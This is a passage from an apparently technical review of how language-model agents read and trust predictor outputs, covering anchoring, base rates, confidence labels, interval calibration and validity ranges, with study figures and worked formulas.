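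A false assurance could be harder to refute than a false alarm, because the model has to establish that no check exists rather than find one. To test this, Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so during the audits it was mostly failing to check the claims rather than failing to understand them. Difficulty still explains part of the gap. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

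In the same test, DeepSeek-chat also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Some of its success against false alarms may therefore come from a general readiness to dismiss warnings.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Liu and Gao pooled several sets of functions for DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-Plus, false assurances lowered each model's performance by 8 points, compared with 19 points in the worst cases. The prompt also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to believe every note. That description applied equally to alarms and assurances, so it does not obviously explain the asymmetry, but without it the models might have trusted the assurances less.

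### What this suggests about "low risk"

Many predictors return reassuring results: a patient is at low risk, a transaction looks normal, a compound is probably not toxic. Liu and Gao's results suggest that an agent may accept such a result without looking further but investigate a result of "high risk". This is an inference, since they did not test a risk score.

The habit is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The score flags 80% of those 50 (40 patients) and 20% of the other 950 (190 patients), so 83% of its alarms are wrong. It clears the remaining 770 patients, and is wrong about 10 of them, or 1.3%. An agent that can check only some results should therefore usually start with the alarms. But if it checks only alarms, it will not check any of the 10 patients the score missed. Accepting "low risk" becomes overtrust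 when the agent has reason to doubt it, for instance when the patient's notes describe falling blood pressure and rising confusion.

The asymmetry could also be weaker for a risk score, because "high risk" doesn't show the model where to look, as a note about a missing check does. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested bare verdicts, which are closer to what most predictors return, by telling models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a function as safe or vulnerable. Six of the eight models shifted towards the verdict, a GPT model shifted away from it, and a Mistral model did either, depending on how strongly the cue was worded. Liu and Gao report that this earlier work mainly found a change in how willing the models were to flag code, which would affect both directions about equally. The asymmetry may therefore appear only when the model is given a claim it can check.

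### Choosing between an expert and an algorithm

The agents in these experiments knew little about how often their tool had been right. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed language models the track records of two predictors. Each prompt listed ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' performance, reoffending and airport traffic.

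The main data come from mid-2024, when several models often bet on the algorithm even if the expert had the better record. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. They fitted a logistic regression for the chance of betting on the better predictor:

log-odds = 2.65 + 1.46 · A + 0.66 · L + 0.67 · A · L

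A is 1 if the better predictor is the algorithm and 0 if it is the human, and L is 1 for the larger model in a family. For a typical task, the equation gives these chances of a correct bet:

| Model | Better predictor is the human | Better predictor is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 93% | 98% |
| Larger | 96% | 99.6% |

In the 2024 data, the corresponding figure for a smaller model and a better human was 31%. The newer models thus mostly follow the record. They may still favour algorithms, but the coefficient of 1.46 is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The larger models again chose better, which is further evidence against a general rule that capability increases misplaced trust.

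Bo and colleagues also asked the models to rate their trust in experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, without giving them any track record. In 2024, all the models gave experts higher average ratings. In 2026, the average difference was close to zero for five of the six models and favored algorithms for GPT-5, and all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Between the two rounds, the models' stated preference moved towards algorithms while their bets became less biased. Developers will therefore learn little about how a model will use a predictor by asking whether it trusts one.

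The betting task is easier than most real cases because the prompt includes the evidence about reliability and the two track records differ greatly. The task shows that current models can use a track record when they have one, but a typical tool return does not include one.

### The pull of a number

An agent that moves its estimate towards a prediction may be using the information in the prediction, or it may only be reacting to a number it has just read. Psychologists call the second effect anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one.

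In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) put similar questions to six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. He calculated the probability that each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, and used these probabilities to compute its average answer, rather than collecting written answers. The higher number usually raised this average, by a median of about 7 points across the models. The effect in the human experiment was larger, at 20 points, but the questions differed, so the comparison is loose. The models are also too weak for us to conclude much about today's agents.

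Newer work separates the pull of a number from trust in its source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models the same numbers twice, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The numbers were 1.5 times too high or too low, and an index gives their influence:

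anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the true value is 100, the two numbers are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 120 after the high number and 80 after the low one has an index of about 0.5. An index of 0 means the numbers had no influence, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the numbers did.

For random numbers, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B, and it was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The low values do not prove that strong models are immune to anchoring, because the questions were factual, and Jhang dropped GPT-6.1 Sol from the formal anchoring tests because it could already answer too many of them correctly.

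In an experiment reported in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B ignored anchors completely when it estimated known quantities but followed them almost entirely when the questions concerned invented commodities. Bose points out that this could be rational, because the anchor was the only information the model had. Predictors are most useful in unfamiliar cases like these, so an agent asked about a new compound may follow whatever number it receives, including a bad one. Knowledge alone may not protect a model from anchors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them.

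Findings also conflict on whether more capable models anchor less. According to Jhang's review, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, whereas other researchers found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports strong anchoring in frontier models that negotiated prices with copies of themselves. Some of that influence is reasonable, however, because a negotiator can learn something about the other side from a first offer.

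Jhang's comparison would also work for a predictor. In the shop example, the agent moves from 40 units to 64 after seeing a forecast of 70, which is a weight of 0.8. Suppose the developer presents the same 70 to the agent as a random number and the answer rises to 46, a weight of 0.2. If the two effects add up, only 0.6 of the original 0.8 reflects trust in the forecast, and the agent would still move towards the forecast after learning that it was worthless.

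## How agents read a stated confidence

An agent can use a stated confidence correctly only if it knows what the figure describes and for which cases the developers checked it. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier to estimate the chance that a patient has a certain infection, using a hospital where 10% of patients are infected. The agent works for a clinic where only 1% are, and the classifier returns 50% for a clinic patient. If nothing else differs between the two places, the right figure is about 8%.

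Counting patients shows why. Say the classifier returns 50% for 9% of infected patients and 1% of uninfected ones. Among 10,000 hospital patients, that is 90 of the 1,000 infected and 90 of the 9,000 uninfected, so half of the patients with this score are infected. Among 10,000 clinic patients, it is 9 of the 100 infected and 99 of the 9,900 uninfected, so the share is 9 in 108, or 8.3%. In general, with π for the base rate behind the calibration and π′ for the new one,

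new odds = stated odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here the correction divides the odds by 11, which also turns a stated 90% into 45%. The correction assumes that the classifier gives infected patients the same spread of scores in both places, and likewise for uninfected patients. If the clinic mostly sees early, mild infections, the formula is not enough. The agent also needs both base rates, and few tool returns contain either.

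Language models don't reliably make this correction even when the prompt states the base rate. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked small open models to judge whether texts were written by AI, and told them what share of the texts were AI-written. Models trained only to continue text shifted their log-odds too little. After further training as assistants, some shifted too much, and the size of the shift depended on how the prompt worded the base rate. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and that presenting counts of cases, as in the clinic example, reduces the error in both people and models. A developer who knows the local base rate would do better to correct the probability in the wrapper, where the correction takes one line of code.

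### Four kinds of confidence

Tools return several quantities that an agent might call "confidence", and they mean different things:

| Tool return | What it means | A tempting misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 70% probability of a fault | Of the parts given 70%, about 70% are faulty | The fault is serious |
| 90% interval from −3.3 to −0.7 | About 90% of such intervals contain the true value | All values inside are equally likely |
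| Ensemble spread of 0.1 | Several networks made similar predictions | The prediction is within 0.1 of the truth |
| pLDDT of 90 | The predictor expects the local structure to match experiment closely | The whole structure has a 90% chance of being right |

AlphaFold and similar systems, which predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, report a confidence score called pLDDT. It runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms would agree with an experimental structure. Two parts of a protein can therefore both score well even if their predicted position relative to each other is wrong.

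In *CONFIDE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) tested the pLDDT confidence score on complexes in which a small drug molecule, a "molecular glue", holds two proteins together. Its rank correlation with the accuracy of the structure was only 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In one complex, the predictor Boltz-1 placed some atoms less than 1.5 ångströms apart, a physically abnormal clash that the pLDDT did not reveal. An agent could find such clashes with a short program that measures the distances between atoms.

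Gao and colleagues propose a second score, based on how the network's internal representation changes while it generates the structure. Combining it with pLDDT raised the correlation to 0.73. But they chose the weights by trying every pair of whole numbers from −10 to 10 and reporting the best result, so the gain on new complexes would probably be smaller.

A score can also be accurate but irrelevant to the user's question. In another of Gao and colleagues' tests, mutations changed how strongly a protein called BTK binds a drug, and the correlation between these changes and pLDDT was 0.03. An agent that cites a high pLDDT as evidence of strong binding has misread the score, even if the predicted structure is accurate.

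### Reliability labels on wrong results

Agents don't always look at the confidence figures available to them. Wang and Vemuri's agents, for example, rarely requested their classifier's anomaly score. To make sure that agents saw a stated confidence, Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to altered search results and told six models to consider the labels. The altered results all supported a wrong answer.

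| Reliability label | Mean adoption of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| "High" | 74.9% |

Raising the stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.95 increased adoption by only 2.2 percentage points. The effect would have been far larger if the agents had taken the number literally. For example, an agent might give its own answer a 60% chance of being right and then find a search result that contradicts it. If the two err independently and cannot both be right, the odds favour the agent's answer by 0.6 · 0.9 to 0.4 · 0.1, or 13.5 to 1, when the search result's stated confidence is 0.10, and favour the search result by nearly 13 to 1 when it is 0.95.

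The verbal labels had about twice the effect of the numerical ones, and all six models adopted fewer wrong answers under "Low" than under "High". The comparison with no label is harder to interpret, because adoption by GPT-OSS-20B fell from 81.4% without a label to 72.5% with a label of 0.95, which should have made the result more credible. It fell further when the label only named a source, such as Wikipedia. At least for this model, much of the drop seems to come from having any label, or from the instruction to consider it.

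These results don't show how agents would use a calibrated predictor. The labels were unrelated to the truth, so an agent that followed them perfectly would have adopted nearly every wrong answer marked 0.95 and appeared to perform worse as a result. It is also unclear whether "reliability 0.10" describes the website, the article or the particular claim, whereas a predictor's 10% refers to the specific case. Without search, the six models could answer only about half of the questions, so on the other half a doubtful result may have been the only answer they had.

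Developers should not assume that an agent will act on a probability just because it appears in a tool's output. The models that Bo and colleagues tested made much better use of track records, but they only had to choose the better of two predictors.

### From numbers to words and back

A wrapper or a sub-agent may replace a probability with a word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Some people put it near zero and others near 50%.

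The models also converted random numbers into words and, in a separate query, back into numbers. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. If a small model summarises a predictor's output in words, the agent that reads the summary may learn almost nothing about the probability.

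An agent's own opinion can also distort how it reads a stated confidence. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models took the same expression to mean a higher probability when they believed the statement attached to it. An agent that reads a predictor's "likely" this way counts its own belief twice, first when interpreting the word and again when weighing the prediction against what it already thought.

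Stating a numerical range next to each confidence word removes much of the ambiguity. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this for ten expressions, with "Likely" standing for 60–70% and "Highly likely" for 80–90%. But if the predictor returned a number, passing on that number is simpler.

### The agent's own intervals

When a predictor returns no interval, or when an agent combines several sources, the agent has to judge the uncertainty itself. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested how well models do this with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Three small models, now old, gave intervals with a stated confidence of 99%, but the intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time.

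Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer in 63% of cases when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only a slice of its own probability distribution on each attempt and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability and the model states an interval with confidence 1 − α, then

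actual coverage = β · (1 − α)

With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59% at a stated confidence of 90% and 64% at 99%, close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved. Some evidence also suggests that the model had information about the missing tails. Coverage rose to 85–90% when Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, instead of asking it for an interval.

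Newer models do better but are still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a news search tool and asked them for 90% intervals on 1,000 quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value in 79.1% of cases, GPT-5.4's in 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's in 61.5%. None of the 11 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

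Coverage was lowest for large quantities. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage was also seven points lower, at 68.2%, when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level than when it asked for 90%. Unlike the models in FermiEval, the three that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, though not by enough. All 11 models also tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further off, so interval width gave some indication of which questions were difficult.

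This kind of overconfidence can make an agent rely too little on a good predictor. If errors follow a bell curve, an agent whose 90% intervals contain only 75% of true values has a typical error about 1.4 times as large as its intervals imply. In the shop example, the agent assigns its own estimate of 40 units a standard deviation of 20, and therefore gives the forecast of 70 a weight of 0.8. If the true standard deviation is 29, the weight should be 0.89 and the order should be 67 units instead of 64. The loss is small here, but it grows with the agent's overconfidence.

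### Confidence after using a tool

Using a tool can also change how confident an agent is in its final answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* measured this for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in three versions: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after training to use one. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that all three versions answered wrongly, so lower is better.

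| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (Natural Questions) | Web search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Facts (HotpotQA) | Web search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code interpreter | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code interpreter | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. The code interpreter made it less confident in them, though its confidence was still 87%, which is far too high. The paper attributes the difference to search results being noisy, while a code interpreter gives definite feedback that keeps the model's reasoning in check. But the two tools were tested on different kinds of question, so the subject could account for part of the difference.

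It is hard to say whether a predictor would raise or lower an agent's confidence. Like a code interpreter, most predictors return the same numerical output for the same input. But they can be wrong as often as a search engine, and a wrong prediction produces no error message. If agents lose confidence because they see programs fail, a predictor may well have the same effect as search, since it gives no such sign of failure.

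### Acting against a stated belief

Even a well-calibrated confidence is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, call this mismatch an "action-belief gap". They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by measuring their confidence in one conversation and their behaviour in another.

In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet on them at the odds of a prediction market. A model that estimates a 70% chance should bet on the event if the market's odds imply 50%, and against it if they imply 90%. No model followed its own estimate in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

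Some adjustment towards the market would be sensible, because market odds are informative, but moving partway should make a bet smaller, not reverse it. The models could also handle the arithmetic, at least for a fair coin, where six of the seven picked the better side in most or all cases when maximising expected winnings. They may still bet on the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one, a mistake the coin test can't reveal because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

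The second experiment more closely resembles an agent deciding whether to consult a predictor. The models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct, only if they were unsure. Most called it somewhat more often when their confidence was low. For Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B, confidence measured in one of the two ways had almost no relation to how often they called the tool.

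In the third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were generally more likely to give up answers they were less confident in, but the relation was again only moderate. The Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller open models.

Models' confidence is loosely linked to their actions. Better calibration only weakly predicted more consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Both figures are rough because they come from only seven models. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements may not capture the confidence a model acts on, if it has a single such confidence at all.

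*MIRROR* (2026) found a similar gap in 16 models. The models that could identify their weak subjects better than chance still failed to act on that knowledge in 56.2% of cases from those subjects. Showing the models their own scores was not enough to fix this.

### A market panel and an unpredictable question

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) studies how agents respond to professional-looking data that cannot answer the question. Aggarwal asked twelve models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, call a search tool or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The price rose in half of the 40 cases and fell in the other half. Aggarwal counted any probability, even one close to 50%, as a commitment.

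| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel raised commitment by 48 points, but the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose from just 4.7 to 7.7 points. So the panel mostly affected whether the models answered, with little effect on the probabilities they gave. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel was 7.5%. Many of the commitments were therefore answers like 55%, which overstate the evidence only slightly.

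The answers still had a mean squared error of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 that always answering 50% would have scored. When the models stated a 55–65% chance of a price rise, the price rose in only 35% of cases. That figure probably reflects the period more than the models, because they mostly followed recent price trends, agreed with each other 90% of the time and were all judged on the same 40 cases.

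In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced real values with values from other dates. Commitment was 24.5% with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% when every number was false. Aggarwal treats this as evidence that presentation, not information, drives the effect. But the models could not detect the substitution, and even a perfectly rational agent would respond the same way to real and false numbers it could not tell apart. The stronger evidence is that real indicators raised commitment at all, although they had no predictive value.

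Most of that rise came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the full one. Four models never committed, and three nearly always did. These differences between models do not seem stable. With the full panel, Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 12.5% of these cases, but it committed in 86.1% of cases in a separate set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 45.8% in the first set to zero in the second.

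The models could recognise the problem. When first asked to classify whether the question could be answered in advance, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and the rate at which they committed to an answer with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered that rate only to 47.6%. The models also answered nearly every question that the panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and got 99.9% of them right.

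Declining to answer is not always the better choice for an agent that calls a predictor. In the weather cases, the question was whether it would rain in ten days, and the full panel included a rain probability from a real type of forecasting model, which has modest skill that far ahead. Aggarwal concedes that a model that reads 24% and answers about 24% may be behaving correctly, although the study counts this as committing to an answer that can't be known. If the forecast is calibrated, 24% is the faithful answer, and refusing to give it would be undertrust.

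## Predictions used outside the range where they hold

A calibrated forecast deserves trust only for cases like those on which its developers checked it. The validity range describes those cases. For compound K's predictor, this range consists of limits on molar mass and temperature, and a line of code can check whether a request falls within them. Chemists call the range an applicability domain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development asks developers to define one in its 2004 principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure.

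Checking each input against its own limits can miss unusual combinations. Suppose developers fit a linear model to 30 compounds, with molar mass and surface area as inputs. Heavier molecules usually have larger surfaces, so the two inputs correlate at 0.9. A new compound contains several iodine atoms, which makes it heavy but compact. Its mass is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and its surface area 1.5 below. Both values are well within the limits, but no training compound has a similar combination of mass and surface area.

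Leverage measures how far an input lies from the bulk of the training data and takes such correlations into account:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the new compound's list of inputs, with a 1 in front for the model's constant term, and X is a table with one such row per training compound. For n compounds and two inputs, z₁ and z₂, in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

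h = (1/n) · [1 + (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

For the iodine compound, the fraction is 8.55/0.19 = 45, so its leverage is h = 46/30 = 1.53. A compound with both inputs 1.5 standard deviations above average has a leverage of only 0.11. The average leverage of the training compounds is the number of fitted coefficients divided by n, here 3/30 = 0.1. A common warning threshold is three times that average, or 0.3, and the iodine compound is far above it.

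If the linear model is correct, the typical prediction error is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the compound's leverage, so it is only about 50% larger for the iodine compound than for the ordinary one. The greater danger is that the linear relationship may not hold for compounds like this, which leverage does not measure.

Neural networks have no equally simple formula, so their developers often measure the distance from a new molecule to its nearest neighbours in the training data and set a cutoff at the distance where errors on held-out molecules become unacceptable.

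### Ensembles and conformal intervals

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is easier for an agent to use, because it requires no access to the training data. It is most informative where those data are sparse but not absent. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) studies a predictor for laser powder bed fusion, a kind of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal powder. The predictor estimates the shape of the melted pool from the laser's power and speed, and that shape indicates the likely type of defect, if any.

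To find out how few simulations the predictor needs, they drew from its existing training simulations in steps. At each step they fitted 15 versions of the predictor, each to a random resample of the simulations drawn so far, then added the simulations on which the versions disagreed most. With 50 simulations chosen this way, the predictor classified 94.1% of test cases correctly, compared with 92.6% when the simulations were spread out. About 70% of the chosen simulations were near a boundary between defect types, as were all 16 of the training simulations that the full predictor misclassified. The gain is small, and every simulation was within the predictor's range. Earlier work on interatomic potentials found that an ensemble's disagreement can level off or even shrink far outside the range where its predictions hold.

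Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Developers take, say, 99 cases that the predictor did not train on, sort its errors by size, and use the 90th smallest as the margin on either side. If the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the margin 90% of the time, however poor the predictor is.

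The guarantee no longer holds when the data change, because the new errors are no longer equally likely to fall at each rank among the past errors. K's interval of ±1.3 log units contains 90% of true values if the typical error is 0.8. If an unfamiliar class of compounds doubles that error to 1.6, the same interval contains about 58%, and the tool's output doesn't show the change. Developers can sometimes repair the interval by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but they need to know how the two groups differ and have enough similar cases.

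### Agents that ask for a prediction outside the range

Few studies have directly tested what an agent does when it calls a predictor outside its range. In the clearest test, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani connected their predictor to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. They built the predictor by fitting polynomials to 279 simulations of one steel, with powers of 160 to 430 watts and speeds of 100 to 1,500 millimetres per second. The simulations fill nearly the whole grid between these limits, so checking each input separately is enough to tell whether a query is in range.

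When a requested value exceeds a limit, the server replaces it with that limit (called clamping) and flags the result. A request for 500 watts therefore returns the prediction for 430 watts, which would seriously mislead a user who never learned of the change. The agent had instructions to report the values actually used, and it did so in all 50 out-of-range runs.

But in eight of those runs, the agent also gave a wrong training range, such as "160–240 W". The tool had returned the clamped value but not the range, and the agent filled in the missing limit itself. After Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added the range to the tool's output, the agent gave it correctly in all 50 new runs.

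The experiment shows that an agent can pass on a range warning when the software supplies one and the instructions ask for it, but not whether the agent would have noticed the problem alone. Software cannot clamp a condition that is not an input, such as the diameter of the laser beam or the make of the machine, so the agent has to recognise that the prediction does not account for it. The agent told the user this in 43 of 50 runs with such conditions. Five of the seven failures came from one prompt that named a machine.

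*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included ten out-of-scope questions in its test of a drug-discovery agent, including one about a metal-organic framework (a porous crystal). The agent seldom recognised that the requested class of molecule was outside its scope. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, and a language model scored the answers. The printing agent did better, declining to give its steel predictions for other alloys in all 25 runs, but its server returns an error for any other material, which probably explains much of the difference.

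Another problem is that an agent's search for the best input often ends at the edge of the range. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani looked for settings that minimise spatter, the molten droplets that cause flaws in later layers. In 10 of 17 searches, the best power or speed was within 5% of the edge of the training range, usually at the lowest power.

They therefore built a second search tool that keeps a margin from these edges and from the defect thresholds. Its settings had a median of 36% more predicted spatter. In simulations of machine variation and predictor error, the median chance that a setting stayed free of predicted defects rose from 72% to 91%. The margin at the edge of the range contributed nothing to this gain. However, a real predictor's errors would probably grow towards the edge, and the simulated errors did not, so the test could not have shown this margin's benefit.

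### Familiar formulas in the wrong conditions

The best controlled evidence is about formulas that language models recall from training, so it applies to other models' predictions only by analogy. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, where a familiar formula works under some conditions but not others.

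Carbon dioxide is one example. Its radiative forcing (the extra energy it traps, in watts per square metre) grows with the logarithm of its concentration C. Starting from 280 parts per million,

F = 5.35 · ln(C/280)

For small changes, a straight line is nearly as good:

F ≈ 5.35 · (C − 280)/280

At 290 parts per million, the logarithmic formula gives 0.188 W/m² and the linear one gives 0.191 W/m². For a doubling to 560 parts per million, the logarithmic formula gives 3.71 W/m² and the linear one gives 5.35 W/m², which is 44% too high. The linear formula's relative error is roughly half the relative rise in concentration, so someone who can accept a 5% error can use it up to about 308 parts per million.

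Ran and colleagues wrote each problem in four versions. The familiar formula holds in the first. The second changes one condition so that the formula fails. The third adds a warning that the standard treatment does not apply, and the fourth replaces that warning with the correct formula. The models wrote a program to calculate each answer, which had to be within 5% of the correct value.

The open models, most of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, made up 16 configurations. In every one, accuracy was lower when the familiar formula failed than when it held, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value that the familiar formula gives, so many errors came from using that formula and not from faulty arithmetic. The resulting values can look perfectly ordinary:

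| Quantity | Condition that breaks the formula | Familiar formula | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from melting snow | Snow is below 0 °C | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Settling speed of a tiny particle | Its size is close to the distance air molecules travel between collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Width of a spectral line | Pressure is low | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |
| Velocity shown by a radar | True speed exceeds the radar's limit | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |

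The warning alone recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points of accuracy, while the correct formula recovered most of what was lost. One explanation is that the models detected the problem but had no better formula to use. DeepSeek V4 Flash also often failed to pick the right formula out of a handbook of 60. In a test on 17 mechanisms, it solved 23% of the problems without help, 54% with the handbook, and 97% when given only the right formula.

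Even when DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised that the standard formula did not apply, it did not solve the problem differently. When asked whether the formula applied, the model said no for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it held, so its judgement had some value. But among its wrong answers to problems where the formula failed, 53% matched the formula when the model had called it invalid, and 52% when the model had called it valid. Similarly, the Qwen models that accepted wrong numbers from a code executor often had the correct value in their reasoning.

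Stronger models with extended reasoning do far better. On 46 held-out textbook problems in which one changed condition invalidates the usual method, frontier models scored 97–99% with reasoning on. Without it, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 56.5%. The large losses are therefore not a good estimate for the best current agents, at least on textbook-style problems. Reasoning did not consistently narrow the gap for the smaller open models on the 72 mechanisms.

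Training for correct answers does not necessarily teach a model to judge when a formula applies. When Ran and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for correct answers, it became worse at telling valid from invalid uses of the standard formula on the mechanisms it learned to solve. The rate at which it called the formula invalid when the formula failed, minus the rate when the formula held, fell by 15.2 points.

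An agent with a predictor usually cannot see the formula inside it, so it is less likely than the models in this experiment to recognise a breakdown from its own knowledge of physics. But it may be able to decline to answer or request a measurement, whereas these models had to produce a number. In the database experiment by Dip and colleagues, wrong answers fell sharply once the agent could reply that a count could not be determined. A range warning could therefore be more useful to an agent with that option than the bare warning was here.

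### Surrogates on new materials

Agents that design materials often rely on surrogate models for compounds that nobody has studied. Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *LLEMA*, built an agent that proposes crystals and looks up their properties in a database. If the database has no entry, surrogate models predict the missing values. Abhyankar and colleagues call all crystals missing from the database "out-of-distribution", although some may closely resemble the surrogates' training data.

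They took 150 crystals that had met the requirements of four design tasks and recalculated their properties with density functional theory, the slower quantum-mechanical method that these surrogates stand in for. Of the 150, 144 still met the requirements. This is good evidence that the surrogates worked as a filter on these tasks, but weaker evidence that their numbers were accurate, because some requirements are very loose. In the task on harvesting energy from vibrations, for instance, the dielectric constant could range from 10 to 8,000. The check also covered only accepted crystals, so it doesn't measure how many good ones the surrogates rejected.

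In another run, Abhyankar and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every prediction, and 141 of 150 crystals passed the recalculation. But a predictor used outside its range may be wrong in the same direction for a whole family of materials. This run provides little evidence about such errors, because random noise averages out over many crystals.

Mok, Back and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Design of Single Atom Catalysts*, checked their surrogate model for systematic errors before running their agents. The agents modify catalysts in which single metal atoms sit in a sheet of carbon, and the surrogate predicts how strongly each catalyst binds the molecules formed during the reaction. The surrogate's training data contained no catalysts of this type, so they built a test set with density functional theory. The average error in binding energy was 0.346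 electronvolts (eV). They accepted it because the errors were consistently in the same direction, so the surrogate could still capture relative changes in binding.

A constant error in predicted binding energies does not affect their ranking, but it can still mislead an agent choosing a catalyst, because the best catalyst binds the reacting molecules neither too strongly nor too weakly. If every predicted energy is 0.35 eV too low, an agent that aims for the ideal value will choose catalysts whose true energies are 0.35 eV above it. A constant error is easy to subtract once someone has measured it, which is a strong reason to test for one before using the predictions.

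### Failures that a range check misses

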